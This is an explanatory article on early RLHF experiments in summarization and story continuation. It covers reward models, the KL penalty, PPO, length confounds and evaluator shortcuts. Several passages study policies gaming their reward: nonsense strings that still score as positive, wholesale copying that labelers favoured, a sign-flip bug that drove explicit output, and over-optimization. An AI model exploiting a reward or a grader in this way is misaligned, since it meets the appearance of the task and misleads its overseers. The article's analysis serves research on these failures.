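# Length confounds and evaluator shortcuts in early RLHF summarization and text continuation

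## How human comparisons trained summarizers in 2019 and 2020

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare outputs, a neural network learns to predict which ones they will choose, and the model is trained to produce outputs that the network scores highly. Researchers had tried the method on Atari games and simulated robots before two overlapping teams at OpenAI applied it to text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained models to continue passages from books in a given style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained larger models to summarize Reddit posts.

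In both projects, paid labelers chose the trained models' summaries over human-written ones more often than not. Part of that success came from easily visible features. Labelers in 2019 favored summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the 2020 models learned to write longer summaries. How far the labelers' approval reflects better summaries depends on how their choices shape a trained model, so this section begins with the training process.

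Researchers usually train a summarizer to imitate human-written summaries, and call the result a supervised baseline. Stiennon and colleagues object that this training does not distinguish serious errors, such as an invented fact, from harmless ones, such as a different synonym. It also teaches the model to reproduce weak examples along with good ones. People can make these distinctions but find it hard to express their judgments as numbers. Ziegler and colleagues at first asked labelers to rate outputs from 1 to 10, but two good labelers often used the scale differently, and ratings drifted as the model's outputs changed, so they asked labelers to pick the best output instead.

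### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the "policy", a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action. Here, each action is a token, which is a word or piece of a word.

1. The researchers take an input, such as a Reddit post, and sample several outputs for it.
2. A labeler reads the input and picks the best output. One such judgment is a comparison.
3. The researchers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This network takes an input and an output and gives back a single number, which should be higher for outputs that labelers would choose.
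4. The policy writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more probable.

The researchers can then sample from the improved policy, collect more comparisons and go round again.

During training, the reward model evaluates far more outputs than labelers do. In the 2019 summarization runs, labelers made 60,000 comparisons, while the reward model scored 2 million outputs from the policy. In 2020, the figures were about 65,000 comparisons and 1 million outputs. Any systematic error in the reward model can therefore affect the policy many times.

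### From choices to scores

The reward model starts as a copy of a language model, to which the researchers attach a new output layer that produces one number. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score it gives output $y$ on input $x$. In 2019 labelers chose among four outputs, and the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, was

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

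where $y_b$ is the output the labeler chose, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons and log is the natural logarithm. The fraction is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeler's choice.

Suppose the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0. Raising $e$ to each gives 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11. If the labeler chose the output with score 2, the fraction is 7.39/12.11, or 0.61, and the loss is 0.49. If the labeler chose one of the outputs with score 0, the fraction is 0.08 and the loss is 2.49. Training raises the score of the chosen output and lowers the others.

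In 2020 labelers chose between two summaries. With two options the same fraction depends only on the difference between the scores, and the loss becomes

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_{1-i})\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $y_i$ is the summary the labeler chose. If the chosen summary scores 1.2 and the other 0.7, the difference is 0.5, the predicted probability is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. Had the labeler chosen the other summary, the loss would have been 0.97. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1.

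Ziegler and colleagues omit the minus sign from their printed loss, as do Stiennon and colleagues in the NeurIPS version of their 2020 paper. Taken literally, these formulas would train a reward model to give the labeler's choice the lowest score. The omission is evidently a typo, since the reward models did learn to predict labelers' choices. A later revision of the 2020 paper restores the minus sign, which also appears in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of the 2020 project.

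The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. The researchers therefore had to choose a zero point. In 2019 they shifted and scaled the scores so that outputs from the starting model had mean 0 and variance 1. In 2020 they set the average score of the human-written summaries to 0.

In one example from the reproduction, the reward model gave a score of −1.66 to the human-written summary and 2.87 to the trained policy's summary of a post by someone who has fallen for a friend while living with a girlfriend. Under the formula, that gap means a 99% chance that a labeler would choose the policy's summary. That estimate is somewhat doubtful, because reward models of that size agreed with labelers on 69% of the comparisons held back from training, and Huang and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were imperfectly calibrated.

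### The penalty for drifting away

If the policy trained on the reward model's score alone, it could wander into text unlike anything labelers had compared, where the score means little. Both teams therefore subtracted a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy gives to output $y$ for input $x$, $\rho(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the term is called the KL penalty. The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

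Suppose a summary scores 2.0 and β is 0.05, the value in the main runs of 2020. If the policy has become 1.2 million times as likely to write that summary as the starting model was, the log ratio is about 14, so the penalty is 0.7 and the reward is 1.3. Over 40 tokens, that ratio means each token is about 1.4 times as likely on average. The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy was also 14 nats from its starting point on average. A second summary that scores only 1.6 but has a log ratio of 2 would have a penalty of 0.1 and a reward of 1.5, so training would favor it over the first.

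In 2019 the penalty weight β was 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the continuation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to bring the policy to a chosen distance from the starting model. Those tasks depended heavily on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labelers judged only style. In a trial that used a product-review classifier instead of labelers, a policy trained for positive sentiment without the penalty produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly".

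### PPO in outline

The algorithm that adjusts the policy is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The policy generates a batch of outputs, PPO makes several passes over that batch to improve the policy, and the cycle repeats.

The reward model scores only complete outputs, so PPO needs a way to assign credit to individual tokens. Another network, the value function, estimates at each token how much reward the finished text will receive. PPO makes a token more probable when the outcome is better than the estimate (a positive "advantage") and less probable when it is worse (a negative advantage). In one summary shown by Huang and colleagues, the reward model's score of 4.50 is assigned to the marker that ends the text, and every other token receives only its own share of the KL penalty.

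PPO also limits how much a single batch can change the policy. Suppose the old policy gives a token a probability of 0.10, and the token has a positive advantage. With the usual clipping setting of 20%, the objective stops rewarding increases once the probability passes 0.12. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a strict limit on each update that avoids the extra computation a strict limit requires. The policy can still move far over many small updates, and the KL penalty restrains that total distance.

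Later methods shorten the procedure. Direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the most widely used, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or PPO, but the policy still learns from which output the labeler chose.

### Online and batched collection

As a policy trains, its writing becomes quite different from the starting model's, so a reward model trained only on the starting model's outputs soon has to score unfamiliar text. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this in their summarization runs by collecting labels online, while the policy was training. They fitted the reward model once at the start and refitted it 19 times during the run. Labels had to come back fast, and *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, OpenAI's 2019 public account of the project, reports a typical delay of about 30 minutes. A bug in any part of the system could break the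 whole run, and the team often discovered a drop in label quality only after training had ended. For comparison, the team also ran an offline version, with every label collected on the starting model's outputs.

By the end of the project, the 2019 team had settled on batches as a better compromise, and Stiennon and colleagues adopted them in 2020. They sent labelers a large batch of pairs, retrained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, trained new policies, and then prepared another batch. They called this process "offline", although the 2019 team's term for it was "batched". The pairs included human-written summaries as well as summaries from current and earlier policies, and the researchers chose which policies to sample from as they went along. They trained their first reward model on 10,790 comparisons and their last on more than 64,000.

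### Two datasets and two yardsticks

Both projects used two datasets, CNN/DM and TL;DR. CNN/DM pairs articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* with the highlights the news sites published beside them. The articles average 781 tokens and the highlights 56 (See, Liu and Manning, 2017, *Get To The Point*). TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") contains about 3 million Reddit posts, each with a summary by the person who wrote it. Stiennon and colleagues filtered it to 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of those posts concern relationships. The human-written summary that comes with each text is called its reference summary.

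For decades, researchers have distinguished extractive summaries from abstractive ones. An extractive summary consists of passages copied from the source, usually whole sentences. An abstractive summary puts the content into new words, which allows paraphrase and generalization but leaves more room for mistakes.

The standard automatic metric is ROUGE, a set of measures from Chin-Yew Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence in common. Overlap is a crude measure of quality. See and colleagues give the example of an article on people smuggling with the reference "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". The summary "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be valid but scores zero.

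Working at the same time as the first OpenAI team, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, 2019) learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/DM articles and used it to train summarizers. They found that ROUGE's rank correlation with human ratings of individual summaries was below 0.3 and their learned reward tracked those ratings better.

The other point of comparison is lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the source. On CNN/DM it reached a ROUGE-1 score of 40.3, against 39.5 for the best model that See and colleagues built. Much of its success comes from reporters putting the most important facts at the top. See and colleagues also got higher ROUGE scores when they cut articles off after 400 tokens than when they kept 800. ROUGE favors lead-3 too, since copying the source's wording is a safe way to overlap with a reference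 summary. Reddit posts don't put the most important facts first in the same way. Stiennon and colleagues trained on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, mainly because copying does so well on news, and used CNN/DM only to test how their models transferred.

### The two projects side by side

| | Ziegler and colleagues (2019) | Stiennon and colleagues (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters |
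| Starting model in the main summarization runs | GPT-2, with no training on reference summaries | Supervised baseline trained on TL;DR |
| Human labels | 5,000 four-way comparisons for continuation; 60,000 for summarization | 64,832 pairs |
| Collection | Online for summarization; offline for the main continuation models | Batched |
| Longest output | 24 tokens for a continuation; 75 for a summary | 48 tokens |

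Length limits were tighter in 2019 than in 2020. In 2019 the researchers showed labelers only summaries that ended between 55 and 75 tokens, and gave the policy a fixed score of −1 for any other. One summary could therefore be at most a little over a third longer than the one it was compared with. In 2020 one reference summary could be twice as long as another, so length could affect the result much more.

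### Confounds and shortcuts

Length can be a confound when labelers compare summaries. A confound is a difference between two groups that could have produced the result by itself. For example, if pupils who took a new writing course get higher grades than pupils who did not, but also had an extra half hour in the exam, the grades alone cannot show whether the course worked. Similarly, a longer summary may win a comparison because it is better written or merely because it has space for more content.

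The analogy is imperfect because extra exam time has nothing to do with writing ability, while a longer summary may be more useful because it covers more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues call length "a confounding factor" but add that the right length is part of the task and depends on how much a reader values brevity against coverage. An adjustment that removes every effect of length may therefore also remove some real differences in quality.

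An evaluator shortcut is a fault in judging where the evaluator checks an easily spotted feature instead of assessing the quality of the work. For example, a grader with two hundred essays might give high grades to those with a bibliography. Careful pupils tend to list their sources, so the grader will often be right, and will save time by not following the arguments. A labeler who checks only whether a summary's sentences appear in the article takes a similar shortcut. The loss formulas have no term for the labeler's reasons, so a choice made this way counts as much as one made after careful reading.

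## Style judgments on short text continuations in 2019

Before turning to summaries, Ziegler and colleagues tried RLHF on a simpler task. A model read a passage from a book and wrote the next sentence or so, and labelers picked the continuation that best fitted a given style. Labelers had no source to check the continuations against for accuracy, and the continuations were all nearly the same length. Evaluator shortcuts and length confounds were therefore less likely to affect these judgments than judgments of summaries.

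### Two styles and their instructions

The passages came from BookCorpus, a large collection of books, and were 32 to 64 tokens long. The starting model was GPT-2 with some extra training on the same collection.

In the sentiment task, labelers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation. Their instructions were to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator and the mood the events implied, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive.

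In the descriptiveness task, labelers chose the most "vividly descriptive" continuation, judging "both on the quantity and on the vividness of physical details". Only physical details counted, and the best continuations would give a strong sense of how a scene looked, sounded or smelled. Labelers also learned from about 50 comparisons that the researchers had judged, so the written instructions do not define either task completely.

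Neither set of instructions mentions whether a continuation makes sense or fits the story. The researchers left that to the KL penalty.

### A narrow range of lengths

The policy always generated 24 tokens. Huang and colleagues, who later studied the code, note that it kept sampling even after producing an end-of-text marker. The code then looked for the first period from token 16 onward and cut the text there. If it found no period by token 24, labelers never saw the output. During training, such outputs received a fixed reward of −1, which was one standard deviation below the average score of the starting model's outputs.

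Ziegler and colleagues wanted continuations that ended like sentences, because those are easier to compare, so they ended each one at a period between 16 and 24 tokens in. They call this rule a crude approximation. It would, for example, count the period in "Mr." as the end of a sentence. The rule also meant that two continuations could differ in length by at most eight tokens, enough for a phrase such as "her eyes wide in the moonlight".

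The length limit matters most for descriptiveness, because the labelers had to reward the quantity of physical detail, and a continuation of 100 tokens can hold far more of it than one of 20. Ziegler and colleagues did not test the task without a limit, so the effect of removing it can only be inferred. Even careful labelers following the instructions would probably have chosen longer continuations more often, the reward model would have learned to score length highly, and the policy would have learned to write longer text. With the limit in place, a policy could add detail only by packing more into the same space.

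The limit was also easy to remove, since it depended on only a few settings and one function in the code. In *Preference learning for ABC music generation*, gwern (2019) adapted the code to write Irish tunes in a text notation. He raised the output length from 24 tokens to 256, dropped the −1 penalty, and let the policy move much further from its starting point, with a target of 25 nats instead of the 6 used in the original descriptiveness task.

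### What the KL penalty contributed

Ziegler and colleagues set the policy's target distance from the starting model at 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment. Over 24 tokens, a distance of 6 nats means that each token the policy writes is, on average, about 1.3 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model, and 10 nats means about 1.5 times. To keep the policy near its target, the code adjusted the penalty weight β at each step, by at most 2%.

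In the "mock sentiment" task, the researchers replaced human labelers with a classifier so they could study the process with a reward they knew exactly. The classifier predicted whether an Amazon review was positive, and its log odds served as the reward. A simulated labeler always picked the continuation with the highest classifier score. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, a 124-million-parameter policy scored nearly as well as one trained on the classifier directly.

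A known reward also makes it possible to calculate the best policy for a given penalty weight:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r_s(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\rho$ is the starting model and $r_s$ is the classifier's score. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each continuation and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score. (The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1.)

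Suppose a cheerful, ordinary sentence scores 3, a string of nonsense scores 8, and the starting model is a billion times less likely to write the nonsense. With β at 1, the higher score multiplies the relative probability of the nonsense by $e^5$, or about 148, so the policy would still write the ordinary sentence almost every time. With β at 0.2, the factor is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, and the nonsense becomes about 72 times as likely as the ordinary sentence.

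The researchers estimated the reward of this best policy by sampling many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them. After training on 2 million continuations, as in their main experiments, their policies' rewards were still well below this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. They also found that letting a policy move further from the starting model raised its reward but made its text less natural.

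Without any penalty, the policy wrote repetitive strings that hardly varied from passage to passage in the published samples. The classifier still gave this policy's outputs an average score of about 8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive. Its training data consisted of reviews that people had written, so training did not require it to distinguish sense from nonsense. In another trial, the researchers replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable word choice. The policy then produced slightly more varied nonsense, including "Love this ride instantly", which sounds like a fragment of a product review.

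### What labelers preferred

For the main evaluation, Ziegler and colleagues took 1,024 BookCorpus passages held back from training. For each passage, labelers saw two continuations from each of two models and picked the best of the four. Three labelers judged each set, and the majority decided which model won. The table shows how often the policy trained on 5,000 offline labels won.

| Opponent | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
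|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 88% | 86% |
| Policy trained on the review classifier | 77% | not tested |
| Policy trained on 20,000 offline labels | 48% | 47% |
| Policy trained on 5,000 online labels | 50% | 48% |

The effect in the first row is large, though the majority vote of three labelers makes it look somewhat larger than it would with a single labeler. If labelers judged independently and had the same chance of choosing the trained policy on every passage, the majority would choose it 88% of the time when each labeler chose it 78% of the time.

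Using four times as many labels did not clearly improve results, and neither did collecting labels during training. Sampling 1,024 passages gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 47% is barely distinguishable from an even split. The researchers thought variation between training runs was a larger source of error, but they had too few runs to estimate it. For example, they attributed the poor performance of a descriptiveness policy trained on 2,500 labels to chance.

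Ziegler and colleagues suggest that online collection made no difference because the style tasks needed so little data. They point to earlier work in which a language model learned to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples. The short outputs and KL targets may also have helped by keeping the policy's text fairly similar to text that labelers had already compared.

OpenAI acknowledged when it published the results that the same labelers had supplied the training labels and judged the final models. Their approval shows that the policy learned what these people chose, which might differ from what the researchers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" and printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

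They also checked how well the labelers' choices matched their own. Five labelers had answered some of the same questions, and two of the researchers then answered 100 of these for each of two tasks. On sentiment, the rates at which two people picked the same continuation out of four were as follows:

| Pair | Agreement on sentiment |
|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% ± 5 |
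| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 |

(The main text of the paper gives 38% for researchers with labelers, but the appendix assigns that figure to pairs of labelers.)

An agreement rate of 38% is low, and would result if 56% of labelers picked the same favorite and the rest split evenly among the other three continuations. With the same even split, the researchers' 62% rate would require about 78% to pick the favorite. However, all four continuations came from the starting model, so many of them were probably about equally cheerful. Labelers could disagree over such sets while a clear majority still preferred the trained policy, whose continuations differed more obviously from the alternatives.

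On sentiment, labelers agreed with the researchers more often than with each other, as they would if they applied the researchers' standard but less consistently than the researchers did. The difference was six points, and the margins of error are too wide to put much weight on it. On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a standard that the researchers did not.

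### What the trained policies wrote

The published samples show how the policies won. In one passage, three people who want to help terrified villagers approach a constable at a police station. The starting model continued with lines such as a request to speak to an officer. The sentiment policy wrote that the constable waved them in, "his eyes twinkling as he listened to their tales". In its other two samples for that passage, the constable smiles.

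The appendix gives nine sentiment samples from each model, three for each of three passages. Someone smiles, or has a great smile, in seven of the samples from the policy trained on human labels, two from the policy trained on the review classifier, and none from the starting model. Nine samples are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but a preference for smiles would make sense because labelers were supposed to consider the characters' moods, and a smile conveys a good mood in very few tokens.

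The classifier-trained policy was more likely to state approval outright. In a scene with a Viking-sounding cast, it had a character say "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." The line would be natural as praise for a product but is odd in this scene, which may help explain why labelers preferred the other policy 77% of the time.

The descriptiveness policy relied on mentions of the body in a similar way. All nine of its published samples mention a body part, such as a wrinkled nose or fingers digging into flesh, while only one of the starting model's samples does. Such details do not suit every passage. For example, after a conversation about whether a road is safe, the starting model continued the conversation, while the trained policy described a woman crouching in the moonlight.

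These habits are not evidence that labelers took a shortcut, because a smiling character is a sign of a happy scene and a wrinkled nose is a physical detail. But the policies repeatedly used a few easy ways to satisfy the criterion. Labelers compared continuations of one passage at a time, so the procedure did not penalize a policy for giving every passage the same kind of continuation.

The samples also show the limits of the KL penalty, which penalizes departures from the starting model and so can preserve that model's coherence but cannot improve on it. The trained policies wrote grammatical fiction, but the woman in the moonlight is called Kaya, and nobody in the passage has that name. The starting model made similar mistakes, apparently changing a character's name from Ailia to "Ailios" in one continuation of the same passage.

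### A reversed sign

A bug during the project showed how closely a policy could follow the labelers' criteria. A code change had accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored whatever the reward model scored lowest. This would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed natural while becoming as negative as possible.

The labelers' instructions treated sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The policy soon wrote only explicit text, however innocent the passage it was continuing. Labelers marked only the best of four continuations, so the reward model must have learned to give explicit text very low scores mainly from cases where labelers chose a different continuation. That one line of the instructions influenced the policy through thousands of labelers' choices, and optimization took its effect to an extreme.

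The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to halt training, like the cord Toyota's workers can pull to stop a production line.

### Later reproductions

In 2023, before turning to the 2020 summarization project, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the code for both style tasks in newer software. Their learning curves, which track quantities such as the reward score during training, were nearly identical to those from running OpenAI's original code. Because part of the original book data was corrupted or lost, they used a similar dataset in its place. The match supports the description of the training method, but it does not show whether new readers would prefer the results.

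They also found that the balance between style and coherence could depend on how the software handled one small constant in Adam, the optimizer that turns the training signal into changes to the model. The old and new versions of the software handle this constant differently, and the new version made larger updates early in training. In a comparison after two rounds, the largest increase in any token's probability was about 1.8-fold with the new version and 1.2-fold with the old.

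Using a version of Adam that behaved differently from the original had little effect on a small policy's final performance. With the largest version of GPT-2, however, one sentiment run reached a distance of 17.5 nats from the starting model, against a target of 6. Huang and colleagues regarded this as a sign of over-optimization, in which a policy is trained to raise the reward model's score beyond the point where the score is a good guide. They avoided the problem by writing a version of Adam that behaved like the original.

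The original labels are still available for further tests. Hugging Face's *Preference datasets* collection includes about 6,260 rows for each of the two styles.

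## Why labelers chose copied sentences in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarize, with twelve times as many labels as for the style tasks. Labelers preferred the trained policy's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96% of the time. This worried the researchers because the policy had written most of its summaries by copying sentences from the posts, and they thought the human-written summaries were better.

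### The human evaluation

The main policy started from GPT-2 and learned only from labelers' choices, not from the reference summaries. The researchers compared it with the original GPT-2, a supervised baseline, lead-3, the reference summaries, and a combined model that began as the supervised baseline and then also learned from labels. For each pairing, they showed labelers one summary from each side for 1,024 articles or posts. Three labelers judged each pair under the same instructions as in training, and the majority decided the winner.

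| Comparison | Wins on TL;DR | Wins on CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy against starting model | 96% | 91% |
| Trained policy against supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| Trained policy against combined model | 80% | 74% |
| Trained policy against reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Trained policy against lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| Lead-3 against supervised baseline | 97% | 89% |
| Lead-3 against combined model | 75% | 85% |
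| Lead-3 against reference summaries | 97% | 89% |

As with the style tasks, the majority vote makes these wins look larger. Under the same assumptions, a single labeler would choose the policy 88% of the time where the majority vote gives 96%, and about 75% of the time where it gives 84%. Those are still large margins over human-written summaries.

The losses to lead-3 are harder to interpret because results varied between training runs. On TL;DR, the policy trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of the time against one trained on 30,000, which the researchers attributed to noise. A loss of similar size to lead-3 is therefore weak evidence that lead-3 is better. But at best, the policy trained on 60,000 labels was about as popular with these labelers as a rule that copies the first three sentences.

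Collecting labels online seemed to help with summaries, although it made no clear difference to the style tasks. The online policy beat the offline one 64% of the time on TL;DR and 65% on CNN/DM. The paper's introduction gives 71% for TL;DR, which does not match its results table. The researchers also noticed that the offline policy's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate.

The kinds of summary that labelers preferred clearly differed from those that scored well on ROUGE. On both datasets, the main policy had a lower average ROUGE score than the supervised baseline, the combined model and lead-3, and the combined model scored highest. These scores are not independent evidence that labelers were wrong, because ROUGE measures overlap with the reference summaries, and the supervised baseline and the combined model were trained on reference summaries.

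### What the policy copied

OpenAI published the percentage of summary sentences that do not appear in the source, and the copying rates below are 100 minus those figures. The table also shows how many of 30 summaries the researchers judged accurate, meaning that the source supported every statement.

| System | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Accurate, TL;DR | Sentences copied, CNN/DM | Accurate, CNN/DM |
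|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 1% | no count | 3% | no count |
| Starting model | 4% | 6/30 | 8% | 6/30 |
| Supervised baseline | 3% | 8/30 | 16% | 19/30 |
| Combined model | 6% | 11/30 | 30% | 20/30 |
| Trained policy | 71% | 26/30 | 98% | 29/30 |

The copying measure ignores punctuation and capital letters but otherwise counts a sentence as copied only if the whole sentence matches, so it probably understates how much the policy copied from Reddit. In a published summary of a fan's post about the singer Emma Blackery, the policy reproduced four sentences in a row but dropped the word "complicated" from one, so that sentence would count as new.

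The 2019 policy learned to copy through training alone, since nothing in GPT-2's design was specifically meant for copying. See and colleagues had earlier built a summarizer with a component that could point to a word in the source and reproduce it.

One of the published examples is a news story about Solar Impulse 2, an experimental plane trying to fly around the world without fuel. Bad weather had grounded it in Chongqing, China, turning an overnight stop into a stay of two and a half weeks. The 27-word reference summary states that the plane is stuck in China, that it is trying to be the first to make such a flight, and that the project aims to prove the power of renewable energy.

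The trained policy's summary is an exact copy of the article's first two sentences, 50 words in all. Lead-3's summary would probably have been identical, because the researchers cut lead-3 at a period to meet the models' length limits, and the article's third sentence is too long to fit.

The supervised baseline wrote three short sentences on the grounding, the takeoff from Abu Dhabi on March 9 and the renewable energy mission. They cover more of the story than the policy's summary, but a labeler would have to find each fact in the article to check it. The policy's summary takes a few seconds to check, because the same words appear at the top of the article. A careful reader could also reasonably choose the policy's summary because it gives the cause and length of the delay, which the reference leaves out.

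### Skipping the greeting

The policy did not always copy from the start of the source. To see when it did, the researchers counted summaries that began with the same three words as the source. They then looked separately at texts with a preamble, an opening that would make a poor start to a summary. They counted a Reddit post as having a preamble if it began with a word such as "hi", "okay" or "so", and a news article if it had a colon in its first three words, as in "Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown".

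| System | TL;DR, all posts | TL;DR, preamble | CNN/DM, all articles | CNN/DM, preamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.3% | 0% | 10.4% | 1.0% |
| Trained policy | 28.3% | 0.2% | 77.6% | 1.4% |

The policy copied the opening of most news articles but almost never copied a preamble, and Ziegler and colleagues describe their models as "smart copiers". They also point out that the starting model already skipped preambles, so this behavior does not show that the reward model had learned anything beyond a preference for copying.

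A policy trained with a KL penalty could copy far more than GPT-2 and still avoid greetings, even if the reward model does not score useful sentences above greetings. For a given post, the best policy under the penalty multiplies GPT-2's probability of each summary by a factor that depends only on the summary's reward. Suppose GPT-2 is 20 times as likely to begin a summary with the post's second sentence as with its greeting. If the reward model gives both copies the same high score, both become more likely by the same factor, and the ratio stays at 20 to 1.

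### Copying as an easy way to be accurate

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that it was the easiest way to satisfy the instructions given to labelers. Under these instructions, a good summary was useful, made sense on its own and accurately stated the important points. A bad one included information that was not in the source or, for news, quotations that were not word for word in the article.

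The instructions do not list copying as a fault, and a copied sentence avoids every fault they do list because it cannot add information or misquote anyone. They also include no request for brevity or for the summarizer's own words. Labelers also learned from about 100 comparisons that the researchers had judged, so they may have had some guidance beyond the written instructions.

The accuracy counts fit this explanation well. The samples are small, but the differences are large. On TL;DR, 26 accurate summaries out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 70% to 95%, and the supervised baseline's 8 out of 30 with a rate of 14% to 44%. The researchers judged accuracy themselves. They were uneasy about publishing ratings of their own models and did so only in this table.

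Models that paraphrased often did it badly, swapping names or merging sentences that did not belong together. A fan of the singer Emma Blackery wrote that they had no idea why her music was so moving and, separately, that they were jealous of her ability. The supervised baseline turned this into "I'm jealous of Emma Blackery's music and I have no clue why." For a post about mismatched vote counts, the starting model wrote that voters "were not eligible to vote on election night", which has no basis in the post.

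According to the researchers, the starting model sometimes copied, its copies were accurate, labelers chose them, and training made copying more common. This could have happened even if every labeler had checked every fact, because copied summaries would still have tended to win. Matching words against a source is probably easier for a network to learn than judging whether a paraphrase is true, so the reward model could have learned to rely on copying even if the labelers did not.

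However, the account does not explain why the combined model copied so little. The supervised baseline copied 16% of its news sentences, twice the rate of GPT-2. If training simply amplified existing copying, the combined model, which began from that baseline, should have copied at least as much as the model that began from GPT-2. It copied only 30% of its sentences, while the other model copied 98%. On TL;DR, the two starting points copied at nearly the same rate, but the combined model ended at 6% and the other at 71%. Ziegler and colleagues do not explain this difference. Training on references may have made long copied passages very improbable, so that producing them incurred a large KL penalty.

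Copying also does not guarantee a true summary. The post about vote counts gives a made-up example, introduced with "E.g.", of how a machine's total could differ from the reported one. The policy copied the example but left out "E.g.", so its summary presents invented numbers as fact.

A summary can also be accurate but miss the point. In another post, the writer enjoyed the early seasons of a long television series but complains at length about the last one. The policy copied four sentences of praise and stopped before the complaint. The 20-word reference summary includes a verdict on every season, including that the seventh "sucked massively".

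### Why the references lost

Among the models, copying and accuracy rose together, so a labeler judging only accuracy would often have made the same choices as one looking only for copying. The reference summaries help distinguish these motives because they contain almost no copied sentences, yet OpenAI reports in its 2019 account of the project that the researchers found them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. If labelers were rewarding accuracy, the references should have done well against copied text, but labelers preferred lead-3 to them 97% of the time on TL;DR and 89% on CNN/DM.

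The researchers' other explanation is that labelers were using a shortcut, which OpenAI describes as "if the summary copies, then select it." Labelers wanted to work quickly, and finding a sentence in an article takes much less time than deciding whether a paraphrase is fair.

Several of the results fit this rule. Both systems that mostly copied beat the references and the combined model. The rule would not have settled the choice between those two systems, and the results of that comparison were fairly close. But the evaluation did not compare the references with the supervised baseline, which would have tested the rule best. On TL;DR, neither copied more than 3% of its sentences, so labelers would have had to judge on other grounds. If they cared about accuracy, the references should have won easily, since the researchers found only 8 of the baseline's 30 summaries accurate.

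The argument also depends on the references being accurate, and there is reason to doubt that they always looked accurate to labelers. The researchers published no count of how many were accurate, and in a 2020 retest Stiennon and colleagues found that some CNN/DM references add facts not in the article.

The 2019 setup may have made this worse. The researchers cut each source to 500 tokens and apparently showed labelers the shortened version, since they trimmed it to end on a whole sentence for them. The average news article in the dataset is much longer, and the editors who wrote the reference highlights had the full text. A highlight taken from the end of a long article would have looked invented to a labeler who saw only the beginning, and labelers had instructions to mark invention as a fault. Lead-3 could not have this problem because it copies the article's first three sentences. This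 explanation is an inference, since Ziegler and colleagues do not mention it, but if it is right, the references would have lost some comparisons even with careful labelers.

Reddit posts are shorter, so cutting them matters less, but their reference summaries have another weakness. Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017) built the dataset described in *TL;DR* by splitting posts at the expression "TL;DR" and treating whatever followed as the summary. They note that Reddit users write these lines for various purposes, including to ask a question or pass judgment. The reference for the post about the singer is "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A labeler who preferred four copied sentences to that reference was not necessarily taking a shortcut.

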